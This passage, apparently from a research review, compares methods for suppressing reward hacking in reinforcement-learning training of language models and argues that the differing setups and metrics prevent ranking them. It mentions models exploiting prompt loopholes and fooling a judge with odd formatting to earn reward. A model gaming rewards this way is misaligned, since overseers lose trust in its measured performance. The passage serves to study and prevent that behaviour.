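These results do not support a ranking of the methods. The experiments with dictionary-based methods and concept ablation trained models on fixed examples, while those with trusted-direction projection, removable adapters and the restraints that leave the weights free used RL. The RL experiments also differed in their loopholes and measures. Trusted-direction projection was evaluated by true reward on math problems, and removable adapters by hack rates on code. A hack rate below 3% on one task does not show that a method is better than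 one that cut hacking by 63% on a harder task.

Deng and colleagues did test two of the methods in the same experiment, and projection kept working far longer than gradient regularization. Gradient regularization may handle the kind of loophole they used badly. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization, their method, could favor an incorrect solution if its reward is stable. A loophole in the prompt may earn reward reliably even when the model's weights change slightly, whereas fooling a judge with odd formatting may depend on exact details.
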